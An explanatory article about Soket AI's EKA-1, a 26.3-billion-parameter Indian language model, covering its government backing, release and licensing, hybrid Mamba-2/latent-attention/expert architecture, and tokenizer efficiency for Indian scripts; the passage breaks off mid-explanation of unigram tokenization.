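# EKA-1: Soket AI's government-backed language model for India

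## The release, the company and the government programme

EKA-1 is a large language model with 26.3 billion parameters from Soket AI, a company of about 20 people in Bengaluru, India. Soket designed it for mathematics, programming, reasoning and agentic use (planning steps, calling tools and running code to finish a task), in Indian languages as well as English. The IndiaAI Mission, an Indian government programme that picked Soket in 2025, provided the computing power. The Mission's parent ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), announced the model on 3 November 2026. Soket published the weights, the numbers needed to run the model, on 1 December. *Eka* is Sanskrit for "one", according to Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026), and EKA-1 is the first model in a planned series, Project EKA.

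Most of the technical detail comes from the developer itself, in Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report*. Following it takes a handful of terms.

### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a very large formula for guessing how a text continues. A separate component, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the formula gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. EKA-1's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

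Parameters are the numbers in the model's formula. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. EKA-1 has 26.3 billion parameters but uses only about 3.6 billion of them, roughly a seventh, to process any one token. These are called the active parameters, and their number affects speed because it determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) notes that neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens establishes how good a model's answers are. People mistakenly use the parameter count as shorthand for quality, as Outlook Business' *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt* did when it told readers that more parameters make an AI more powerful and capable. In Soket's own comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scores 90.9 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short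 programming problems, while the larger Sarvam-30B, from another Indian company, scores 84.8 per cent.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Soket AI pretrained EKA-1 on 6.5 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

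Supervised fine-tuning deals with that by training the model further on a much smaller collection of examples, each a request followed by a good answer, until answering becomes the likely continuation. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and it doesn't need written answers to copy. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored (for example, by whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". The released EKA-1 has had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

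"Weights" is in practice another word for parameters. When a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, users send text to the company's servers and never have a copy of the model. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source, because repeating the training also requires the data and the code.

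### How the IndiaAI Mission chose its developers

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The Tribune's *In less than 24 months, India AI Mission has set up* gives its outlay as 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), which is about 1.2 billion dollars. The money goes to models, computing, datasets and training people. Soket's support comes from the part called IndiaAI Innovation Centre (Foundation Models). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other developers adapt to particular jobs.

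The case for state support is mostly about money. American AI start-ups raised $97 billion in venture funding in 2024, while Indian ones raised $780.5 million, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. India spent 0.65 per cent of its gross domestic product on research and development, compared with 3.5 per cent in the United States. Pretraining a sizeable model takes hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which a start-up funded at Indian levels cannot easily rent at market prices.

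The IndiaAI Mission supplies GPUs through cloud and data-centre companies, which MeitY invited to reserve capacity for government-led AI research. The teams MeitY selects use that capacity at a subsidised price. They also get help with ancillary research expenses, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), which drew on the official statement on EKA-1. Inc42's *Inside India’s High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT* described GPU access as the only clear part of the deal when the government had not settled the full scope of its work with the start-ups.

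The GPU pool grew quickly. The original target was a little over 10,000 GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. The first invitation to providers brought in 19,000, including 13,000 Nvidia H100s, then a top model. Analytics India Magazine's *With 34000 GPUs, IndiaAI Mission Backs Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.AI* put the total at 34,000. It had reached 38,000 by February 2026, when S. Krishnan, MeitY's senior civil servant, described the programme to Asianet Newsable.

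MeitY called for proposals in January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had built a leading model for far less than its international competitors spent, and several Indian AI leaders took that as evidence that they could do something similar.

The call first drew 67 proposals. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, also of Bengaluru, to build a 70-billion-parameter model. Three more start-ups followed:

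- Soket, with a target of 120 billion parameters
- Gan.ai, with 70 billion
- Gnani.ai, with 14 billion and a focus on voice

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, told an audience in Delhi that the teams' goal was "to be among the best in the world in their chosen fields".

By February 2026 the Mission had received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 over two phases, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Twelve firms, apparently the same ones, met Prime Minister Narendra Modi that January. PMIndia (2026), the prime minister's website, lists them: the four chosen first (Sarvam, Soket, Gan.ai and Gnani.ai), then ZenteiQ, BharatGen, Tech Mahindra, Fractal, Avataar, Shodh AI, Genloop and Intellihealth. Officials call all of them start-ups, although Tech Mahindra is a large IT services company and BharatGen is a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology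 Bombay.

Support varies widely across the group. BharatGen received the largest grant in the model-building programme, 988 crore rupees (112 million dollars), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. That is nearly a tenth of the Mission's total outlay.

### Soket AI

Abhishek Upperwal and Mayank Singh founded Soket in 2019, according to VCCircle's *Isomorph, Soket AI pocket early-stage funding* (2026). Its legal name is Soket Labs Technology and Research Private Limited, but press reports call it Soket Labs, Soket AI Labs and, by mistake, Socket AI. The figure of 20 people comes from a short item on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026).

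Upperwal, the chief executive, has a master's degree in computational data science from the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, where he specialised in high-performance computing and large-scale model training. Analytics India Magazine's *Abhishek Upperwal*, a speaker profile, also credits him with designing Pragna-1B, a much smaller model Soket built before EKA-1. Singh is a professor.

Soket has two other products, both recent. LOOP is an open-source harness, which is software that passes a model's tool calls to the right programs and returns the results to the model until a long task is done. Soket Console is a platform for developers. On the day it released EKA-1's weights, Soket announced a $27 million seed round led by the IndiaAI Mission.

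The government selected Soket to build a larger model than EKA-1, with a 2025 target of 120 billion parameters. In March 2026, Upperwal still described a model of that size as the one under construction, in Financial Express' *IT firms eye Soket’s artificial intelligence model* (2026). EKA-1 arrived eight months later with a little over a fifth as many parameters. Soket presents it as a first step, and Singh called it "the beginning, not the destination" in a press release that Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026) reproduced. Sarvam also moved away from its original target of 70 billion parameters, unveiling one model well below that size and one well above it.

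### The announcement of 3 November 2026

MeitY presented EKA-1 together with two models from ZenteiQ, another of the twelve: Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, which have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. ZenteiQ trained both from scratch on Google's AI chips. They support English and ten Indian languages and can run offline on a mobile phone. Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, cited the three models as examples of the programme's range, from light models for everyday devices to heavier ones for companies.

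Krishnan told the news agency ANI that the government wants the models for applications including mathematics, coding, scientific research and cybersecurity, according to Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026). He stressed most that they can run in air-gapped environments, cut off from the internet and other outside networks. He expected this to help with "enterprise-based artificial intelligence, which thus far hasn't really taken off" in India, presumably because many organisations with confidential data will not send it to an outside provider's servers but could run a model in their own building. Krishnan also expected productivity gains across government, industry, research and education, and he promised continued support for refining the models.

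These remarks covered all three models, so it is unclear how much of the list he meant to apply to EKA-1. Upperwal described EKA-1 more narrowly, as a model for India's banking, financial services and cybersecurity.

The other theme was India's strategic autonomy in AI, which Krishnan said such models strengthen. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) uses the now common term "sovereign" for a model that a country's own institutions can build, run and change without a foreign supplier's permission. Part of the idea is training from scratch, as Soket did with EKA-1. Sarvam's earlier Sarvam-M, by contrast, was adapted from Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral.

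EKA-1's training corpus covers 39 natural languages and 100 programming languages, according to the technical report. Soket's December press release included programming languages in its total of over 100, but ANI reported that the model supports more than 100 Indian and international languages as well as programming languages. ANI's claim looks like a misreading of those numbers.

Other Indian developers had already announced several language models in 2026 when Soket released EKA-1. Sarvam unveiled Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B on 18 February at the India AI Impact Summit, as Ommcom News' *Sarvam AI Launches 30B And 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals* (2026) reported. BharatGen launched Param2 17B the same month, a 17-billion-parameter model for governance, education, healthcare and agriculture, according to Organiser's *India launches indigenous AI with Sarvam, Gnani.ai, BharatGen*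 (2026). Like EKA-1 and the Dhīr models, all three use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. NVIDIA also describes work at Chariot, an Indian speech company outside the list of twelve, on an 8-billion-parameter model that turns text into speech in real time. EKA-1 is in the middle of the group by total parameters, close to Sarvam 30B, the Indian model Soket most often compares it with.

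### What Soket published, and under which licence

It is unclear what the public could download in November. ANI reported Krishnan as saying that the models are accessible to researchers, students, companies and the general public through AIKosh, the Mission's online platform for sharing datasets and models. IANS, working from the official statement, reported only that they "can be made accessible" there. AIKosh is a modest channel, with 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025 and 273 AI models in February 2026. Soket launched the open weights itself on 1 December, four weeks after the announcement. It distributes the model through Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing AI models.

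The technical report accompanies the weights, but some version of the text probably existed earlier. The official statement in November described EKA-1 as an "open, sparse hybrid language model" for math, code, reasoning and agentic use, which is almost word for word the first line of the report's abstract.

In that abstract, Soket AI lists the post-trained checkpoint and the tokenizer as released. The checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved after supervised fine-tuning. The abstract does not list the base model, the training code or the 13-trillion-token corpus from which Soket drew the training text. Upperwal told Financial Express in March that Soket was open-sourcing parts of its datasets, so some of the company's data may be public separately.

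With the checkpoint and tokenizer, a bank or ministry can run EKA-1, test it, and fine-tune it on its own documents. The missing base model is an inconvenience mainly for researchers who want to do all the post-training themselves, because they would have to start from a model Soket has already post-trained. The missing data is a bigger loss for anyone checking Soket's claims. Without the corpus, outsiders cannot check whether test questions slipped into training and inflated the scores, and they would need both the corpus and the code to repeat the training.

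Soket released the weights under Apache 2.0, according to a secondhand item on the news aggregator 中财网. This permissive licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution as long as the user keeps the copyright and licence notices. ANI's November report also mentions Apache 2.0, but as the licence for ZenteiQ's Dhīr weights. Apache 2.0 is probably the licence for EKA-1 too, but this is unconfirmed, and a company planning to build a product on the model should go by the licence text in Soket's Hugging Face repository.

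Soket also released the model before finishing its training. The company says in the report that it will add agentic and safety results once reinforcement learning is complete. Business Standard nonetheless called EKA-1 the first of its kind to carry out whole tasks and not just answer questions, although Soket's own introduction says language models are already increasingly used as agents. The missing safety results matter more for open weights than for a hosted service, because a company can withdraw or patch a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

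## How the network processes text

EKA-1 has 52 layers of three types, and every token passes through all of them in order. The 23 Mamba-2 layers keep a running summary of the text, the 6 Multi-Latent Attention layers look up individual earlier tokens, and the 23 Latent Mixture-of-Experts layers transform each token independently of the others. Soket AI interleaves the three types, with about one attention layer for every eight other layers.

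Suppose a bank gives the model a long loan agreement that sets an interest rate of 9.35 per cent on its second page, then asks for the rate at the end. The model first looks up each token's vector, a list of a few thousand numbers adjusted during training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open-weight model with a layout very close to EKA-1's, gives the vector's length as 2,688 numbers. Each layer calculates an update from the token's vector and adds it to that vector. After layer 52, the model compares the result with a learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary, and a closer match makes that entry more probable as the next token.

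Information from page two has to reach the last token's vector for the answer to begin with "9". Only the Mamba-2 and attention layers can carry it there.

### Mamba-2: a summary of fixed size

A Mamba-2 layer goes through the text from left to right and carries a state along, a block of numbers that it updates at every token. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced the design, whose core runs two to eight times faster than that of the original Mamba. A layer has thousands of channels, and each of them does this calculation at token *t*:

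$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

$$y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is a number derived from the current token's vector, $h_t$ is the channel's state (a list of numbers) and $y_t$ is the output. The layer multiplies the old state by $a_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, so that older material fades. It then adds the new input, and the list $B_t$ sets how much goes into each position of the state. The list $C_t$ sets how much of each position goes into the output. A final matrix turns the outputs of all the channels into an update for the token's vector.

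The layer computes new values of $a_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from each token. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) explains that this lets a Mamba layer focus on some inputs and ignore others. At an unimportant word, $a_t$ can be close to 1 and $B_t$ close to zero, which leaves the state almost unchanged, but at "9.35", $B_t$ can be large.

The state stays the same size because each update overwrites the previous state. In Nemotron 3 Nano, a Mamba-2 layer has 64 heads (groups of channels) with 64 channels each, and every channel has a state of 128 numbers. The layer's full state is therefore 524,288 numbers, or 1 MiB at two bytes each, whether the text is ten tokens long or 65,536. The work per token is also constant, so a text twice as long takes twice as long to process.

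The weakness is exact recall. Part of the trouble is fading: with $a_t$ at 0.99 throughout, a thousand tokens reduce an input to 0.004 per cent of its original strength. Training can push $a_t$ closer to 1 where something is worth keeping, but then more and more material piles up in the same state. Writing the recurrence out as a sum over all earlier tokens *s*, as *Visual Mamba* (2024), a survey of the Mamba family, does, makes the second problem visible:

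$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (C_t \cdot B_s)\,(a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1})\, x_s$$

Each earlier token's contribution, after fading, is proportional to how well its $B_s$ matches the current $C_t$. To retrieve one token cleanly, $C_t$ has to match that token's $B_s$ and be at right angles to all the others. But lists of 128 numbers allow only 128 directions at right angles to one another, and a 64K-token document has 512 times as many tokens. A lookup therefore returns a blend of tokens, which is good enough to identify a document's subject or language but not to recover an interest rate or an account number. The layer also can't reread an earlier page after a later question makes clear which details mattered.

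Mamba-2 trains efficiently because its recurrence is mathematically equivalent to a form of attention, as Dao and Gu showed. Software can therefore process whole blocks of known text with large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. It has to go one token at a time only when the model is generating text.

### Latent attention: looking up single tokens

An attention layer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. It computes three vectors from each token: a query, which describes what would be relevant to it, a key, which describes what it offers to others, and a value, which is the content it passes on. Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, gives the standard formula, where *d* is the length of a key:

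$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_i v_i$$

The layer scores each earlier key against the current query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The weights are computed with an exponential function, which magnifies the differences between scores. Scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so a single well-matched token can supply nearly the whole output. In the loan example, the value computed from "9.35" can reach the last token almost unchanged from tens of thousands of tokens away.

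The exponential also increases the computation and memory that attention needs, because each new query must be compared with every earlier key separately. The software therefore stores keys and values in a cache, which grows with the text, and reads the whole cache for each token it writes. Over 65,536 tokens, each attention head (one of several lookups that a layer runs side by side) compares about 2.1 billion query-key pairs. Dborin shows that without the exponential, the sum can be rearranged into one running matrix of fixed size, which leads to the family of designs that includes Mamba-2.

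Multi-Latent Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024, makes each record in that cache smaller. A layer with 32 heads and vectors of 128 numbers would ordinarily store 8,192 numbers per token, half of them keys and half values. Latent attention instead multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix that squeezes it into one short vector $c_i$, the latent, and stores only that. In EKA-1 the cached record has 320 values. Two more learned matrices can expand the latent into the keys and values of all the heads:

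$$k_i = W_K c_i, \qquad v_i = W_V c_i$$

The software does not have to expand the latents while the model is generating text. Since $q \cdot (W_K c_i)$ equals $(W_K^{\top} q) \cdot c_i$, it can transform the one current query and compare it directly with the stored latents. It can also average the latents first and then apply $W_V$ once.

The attention formula gives the same result however the earlier tokens are arranged, so attention layers need a separate way to encode word order. Mamba-2 layers don't, because their recurrence processes tokens in order. In the six attention layers, Soket uses rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This rotation would come between the query and $W_K$ and prevent the shortcut from working. DeepSeek-V2 solved this problem by storing 64 numbers that carry position alongside a latent of 512. EKA-1's 320 values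 may well be a latent of 256 plus 64 numbers for position, but that is a guess from the arithmetic.

Each layer loses any information that its 320 compressed numbers leave out, and the heads do more arithmetic on each number they read. Yang (2026), in *Why MLA and MTP Fight Each Other*, calculates that ordinary attention does exactly one operation per byte of cache when generating text. For latent attention the figure is about twice the number of heads, because every head uses the same latent, once as a key and once as a value. GPUs can usually do far more arithmetic than their memory can supply data for, so the tradeoff tends to be worthwhile.

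The best evidence on whether six attention layers are enough comes from Nemotron 3 Nano, which also has six. NVIDIA reports that it scored 92.9 per cent at 256,000 tokens and 86.3 per cent at a million on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding facts hidden in long texts. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has attention in every layer, scored 89.4 and 77.5. So a model can rely on a lossy summary in most of its layers and still retrieve details well. But Nano's attention layers store somewhat more per token than EKA-1's, and NVIDIA built it for much longer texts than Soket's 64K, so the result is stronger evidence for the layout than for EKA-1 itself.

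### How much memory the text takes up

The size of the attention cache follows from four numbers: 6 layers, 320 values per token, 2 bytes per value and 65,536 tokens.

$$6 \times 320 \times 2 \times 65{,}536 = 251{,}658{,}240 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.23 \text{ GiB}$$

Soket reports about 0.26 GiB for the cache and the Mamba state together. If EKA-1's Mamba-2 layers are the same size as Nemotron 3 Nano's, 23 of them at two bytes per number add 0.022 GiB, bringing the total to 0.257 GiB, which rounds to Soket's figure.

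A hypothetical model with 52 attention layers, each caching 2,048 values per token (8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers each), would need 13 GiB for the same text, 50 times as much as EKA-1. This comparison somewhat overstates EKA-1's advantage because Soket counts its expert layers separately, whereas an ordinary Transformer, the standard design for language models, counts attention and the feed-forward network after it as one layer. EKA-1 has 29 layers that pass information between tokens (23 Mamba-2 and 6 attention), so a fairer comparison is with a model that has 29 attention layers and a 7.25 GiB cache. Reducing the attention layers from 29 to six cuts the cache to 1.5 GiB, and storing 320 values per token in each layer instead of 2,048 cuts it to 0.23 GiB. Most of the saving in gigabytes comes from having so few attention layers.

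The difference matters most when many people use a model at once, because each conversation has its own cache. A hundred conversations of 64K tokens would take about 26 GiB in EKA-1 and 725 GiB in the 29-layer Transformer. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory. For a single user, the cache is small compared with the weights.

On short texts, the Mamba state can take up more memory than the attention cache. At Nano's sizes, the two are equal at about 6,300 tokens, so the Mamba state would be larger in most everyday chats. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka makes a similar point about Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model. Its Mamba state, which NVIDIA stored at higher precision than the attention cache, is larger than the cache at lengths up to 64K tokens.

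### Latent experts: where most of the parameters are

The Mamba-2 and attention layers move information between tokens. The expert layers then work on each token's vector separately. The experts hold most of the model's learned parameters, roughly 93 per cent in Nemotron 3 Nano. An expert is a small network that multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. The name is misleading because the division of work among the experts is learned in training and need not follow subjects such as law or chemistry.

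The latent version comes from NVIDIA researchers. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, describe a layer that, with EKA-1's numbers filled in, works as follows:

1. A small component called the router multiplies the token's full-width vector *x* by a learned matrix, which yields a score for each of the 128 experts.
2. The software keeps the six highest-scoring experts and ignores the other 122 for this token.
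3. Another matrix, $W_{\downarrow}$, compresses the vector to half its width.
4. The six experts process the half-width vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores $p_i$.
5. A last matrix, $W_{\uparrow}$, expands the sum to full width again.

$$y = W_{\uparrow} \sum_{i \in \text{top 6}} p_i \, E_i(W_{\downarrow} x)$$

In the paper's design there are also a few shared experts, which process every token at full width.

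Routing keeps EKA-1's active parameters to about a seventh of the total, which reduces the arithmetic. All 128 experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

Compressing vectors to half width also reduces the time spent fetching weights from memory, which takes up most of a GPU's time when it serves only a few users. Elango and colleagues estimate that on NVIDIA's GB200, an expert would need about 1,400 tokens at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck, and fast-response services typically supply a few hundred. An expert that takes in half-width vectors has matrices half the size, which take half as long to fetch. In large installations that spread the experts over many GPUs, traffic between the GPUs also halves. The whole layer gains less than this, as Raschka points out, because the compressing and expanding matrices add work.

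In tests on a model with 16 billion parameters, Elango and colleagues could compress to a quarter of the original width without losing quality, provided that they also raised the number of experts fourfold. Without the additional experts, quality fell significantly. Their recommended version also activates four times as many experts per token, so it uses the entire saving to improve quality. With 95 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that version scored 34.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 29.3 for a standard mixture of experts of the same size. It gained about half a point in mathematics and about one point in code. In a Mamba-attention hybrid with 73 billion parameters, which is closer to EKA-1's design, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 48.3 to 52.9 and the mathematics score from 78.3 to 80.2.

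EKA-1 should not be credited with these gains, because Soket halved the width without adding experts. The model has 128 experts and activates six per token, the same numbers as Nemotron 3 Nano, where the experts work at full width. Choosing six of 128 experts allows 5.4 billion possible combinations per token. Doubling both numbers, as in the LatentMoE recipe for half width, would allow more than the square of that.

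EKA-1's experts must be bigger than Nano's in some other respect, because halving the width of Nano's experts alone would leave a model of about 17 billion parameters, and EKA-1 has 26.3 billion. Soket may, for example, have enlarged the middle of each expert, which also adds capacity. Elango and colleagues saw a quality loss at quarter width without any such compensation, so their result doesn't show that EKA-1 suffered one. Half width is also a cautious setting. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a far larger open model with the same twofold compression, but it has 384 experts, with eight active per token and two shared.

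### Keeping all the experts busy

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. Experts that do well early in training receive more tokens, improve faster and so receive still more, while others learn almost nothing. Developers usually counter this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use added to the quantity that training minimises. A strong penalty interferes with learning to predict text, because it sends some tokens to less suitable experts and alters the model's parameters to even out use.

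Soket balances the experts without such a penalty. It probably uses the method that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, which gives each expert an adjustable bonus. The software adds the bonus to the expert's score when it picks the top six, but leaves it out when it weights their outputs. After each training step, it lowers the bonus of experts that received more than their share of tokens (6 in 128, or 4.7 per cent) and raises the bonus of those that received less. If an overloaded expert scores 0.62 for a token and another scores 0.60, a bonus of −0.03 for the first sends the token to the second. The bonus changes the selection only when scores are close, and it is not part of the training objective. Elango and colleagues were more cautious in their larger models and combined this method with a very small penalty.

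### Multi-token prediction

Soket also trained EKA-1 with multi-token prediction, in which a small additional module takes the main network's output and predicts tokens beyond the next one. Each position in the training text then provides several prediction targets instead of one, and training pushes the main network somewhat toward output that helps predict what comes later in a sentence.

The module can also make a model write faster through speculative decoding. It drafts a few tokens, and the main network checks them all in one pass, keeps the draft up to the first mistake and supplies the correct token there. This saves time because checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one, as long as fetching weights is the bottleneck. The team behind vLLM (2026), a widely used program for running language models, measured 380 tokens a second per user with speculative decoding and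 140 without it on a model called Inkling. Each pass of the main network yielded 4.5 tokens on average. The speedup depends on how often the drafts are right, so it varies with the model and the kind of text.

EKA-1's Mamba-2 layers and latent attention both complicate speculative decoding. When a draft is rejected, the software can delete its entries from the attention cache, but a Mamba-2 layer has already mixed the rejected tokens into its state, so the software has to save an earlier copy of the state to restore. Latent attention, as Yang's essay explains, already uses much of the spare GPU arithmetic that speculative decoding relies on, so combining the two can gain less than expected. This should affect EKA-1 much less than a model with latent attention throughout, because EKA-1 has only six attention layers.

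### What EKA-1 shares with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3

Soket tests EKA-1 against several models, including Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA released in December 2025, almost a year before EKA-1.

| | EKA-1 | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 / expert / attention layers | 23 / 23 / 6 | 23 / 23 / 6 |
| Experts per layer, and active per token | 128, 6 | 128, 6 (plus 2 shared) |
| Width at which these experts work | half | full |
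| Type of attention | latent | grouped-query |
| Values cached per token in each attention layer | 320 | 512 |
| Attention cache at 65,536 tokens | 0.23 GiB | 0.38 GiB |
| Position information in attention | rotary embeddings | none |
| Multi-token prediction | yes | no |
| Total parameters | 26.3 billion | 31.6 billion |
| Active parameters | about 3.6 billion | 3.6 billion, including embeddings |

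Grouped-query attention, the type in Nano, saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. (NVIDIA's web page for the model gives the number of active experts as five in one place and six in another; the technical report has six.)

EKA-1's layout almost certainly follows Nano's, since five matching numbers are very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, Soket could not have loaded NVIDIA's weights unchanged, because the attention layers, the experts and the vocabulary all have different shapes. Borrowing a published layout is normal practice and a sensible way for such a small company to avoid expensive experiments.

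Two of Soket's other changes to Nano, latent experts and multi-token prediction, also appear in larger models of the same family. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the overview of the series, describes both as features of Super and Ultra. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters that combines them with Mamba-2 and a few attention layers. Latent attention is the main feature that Soket took from outside the family. It makes the attention cache three-eighths smaller than Nano's, which is useful but a small saving compared with the one the shared layout already provided.

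Soket says that others had already studied each of these parts, and that its contribution is to combine them in one model, tune the whole at scale, and pair it with data and a tokenizer for Indian languages, code and mathematics. Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a similar combination. It uses latent attention and latent experts, but has a different fixed-state layer called Kimi Delta Attention in place of Mamba-2, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). By November, *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Rasymas, 2026) described leading open-weight models as caching compressed latents and fixed-size states. EKA-1's architecture is up to date and well suited to long outputs, but the model is distinctive mostly for its languages and data.

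## The tokenizer and performance in Indian languages

The network does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so the computation needed to process a Hindi document depends on how many tokens it is split into. Soket trained its own tokenizer largely to reduce that number. The tokenizer produces far fewer tokens for Indian languages than one designed around English, but EKA-1's scores on Indian-language tests are only middling among models of its size.

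### Why Indian scripts break into small pieces

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one byte for an English letter and three for a character in most Indian scripts. Many of those characters are vowel signs attached to a consonant, so one visual unit can need several characters, as *Comparative Analysis of the Intrinsic Metrics for Tokenizers* notes. The Marathi word बाजारात, "to the market", has four visual units but seven characters and 21 bytes.

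Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Training starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new vocabulary entry until the vocabulary is full. If the training text is mostly English, most entries go to English words and word parts, and words in Indian languages stay split into fragments.

Some tokenizers make this worse when they cut text into words, before any joining. The rule OpenAI used for GPT-2 treats Indian vowel signs as non-letters and cuts there too, so बाजारात always becomes at least seven pieces, however much Marathi the training text contains.

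*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counts the tokens that nine public tokenizers produce. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the Marathi sentence मी आज बाजारात जात आहे ("I am going to the market today") into six tokens. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 averages about one token per character for text in this script, so it should split the same sentence into about 17.

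Tokenizers look more efficient on short everyday sentences, though. The researchers also used 2,009 professionally translated sentences, on which GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 82 per cent more tokens for Marathi than for English. The table shows how many tokens each tokenizer needs per token of the English version.

| Language | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.43 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
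| Marathi | 4.61 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 6.11 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 9.73 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 8.93 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Median of 25 languages | 4.54 | 1.82 | 1.53 |

Tokenizers do worst on scripts that their vocabularies barely include. Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer uses 12.9 tokens in Odia for each token in English. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* reports that Mistral-Nemo's vocabulary has no entries in the Odia script, so the tokenizer has to encode Odia text as bytes. The paper's own tokenizer needed 77 per cent fewer tokens for Odia, mainly because it added 725 Odia entries.

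Extra tokens cost money when a provider charges by the token. Arimbur and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical customer-support bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees (about $600) in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. A bank running EKA-1 on its own machines pays no such fee, but extra tokens still use GPU time and slow its answers. They also reduce how much text the model can take in at once. If a text takes twice as many tokens, a 64K-token context window holds half as much of it.

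The effect on training is harder to measure. A fixed number of training tokens covers less text in a badly tokenized language. Many of the model's predictions also just complete a character or a common word, which teaches it spelling more than meaning. Soket calls this a loss of training signal per token, and it affects languages that already have little text.

### How a unigram tokenizer works

The usual measure of a tokenizer's efficiency is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

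$$\text{fertility} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of words}}$$

Lower fertility is better, and a fertility of 1 means that every word is a single token. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the five words of the Marathi sentence into six tokens, a fertility of 1.2. The English translation has seven words, so if each took one token, its fertility would be only 1, but it would use seven tokens. Fertility is a poor way to compare languages because they divide meaning into words differently. Marathi, for example, puts "to the market" into one word. Fertility works for comparing tokenizers on the same text, which is how Soket used it.

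EKA-1 has a unigram tokenizer, a design introduced by Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*. BPE builds its vocabulary up from small pieces, whereas unigram training starts with far too many pieces and removes the least useful:

1. The software collects a seed vocabulary of every single character plus the most frequent longer strings in the training text.
2. It estimates a probability for each piece. To do this it alternates between working out how likely each way of cutting the text is and recounting the pieces accordingly.
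3. For each piece, it calculates how much less probable the training text would become if that piece were missing.
4. It keeps, for example, the most useful 80 per cent, along with all the single characters, and returns to step 2 until the vocabulary is the right size.

Starting from a million pieces, six rounds at 80 per cent leave about 262,000, close to the size of EKA-1's vocabulary.

To tokenize new text, the software looks for the most probable way to cut it up. The probability of a sequence of pieces $x_1, \dots, x_M$ is the product of the probabilities of the pieces:

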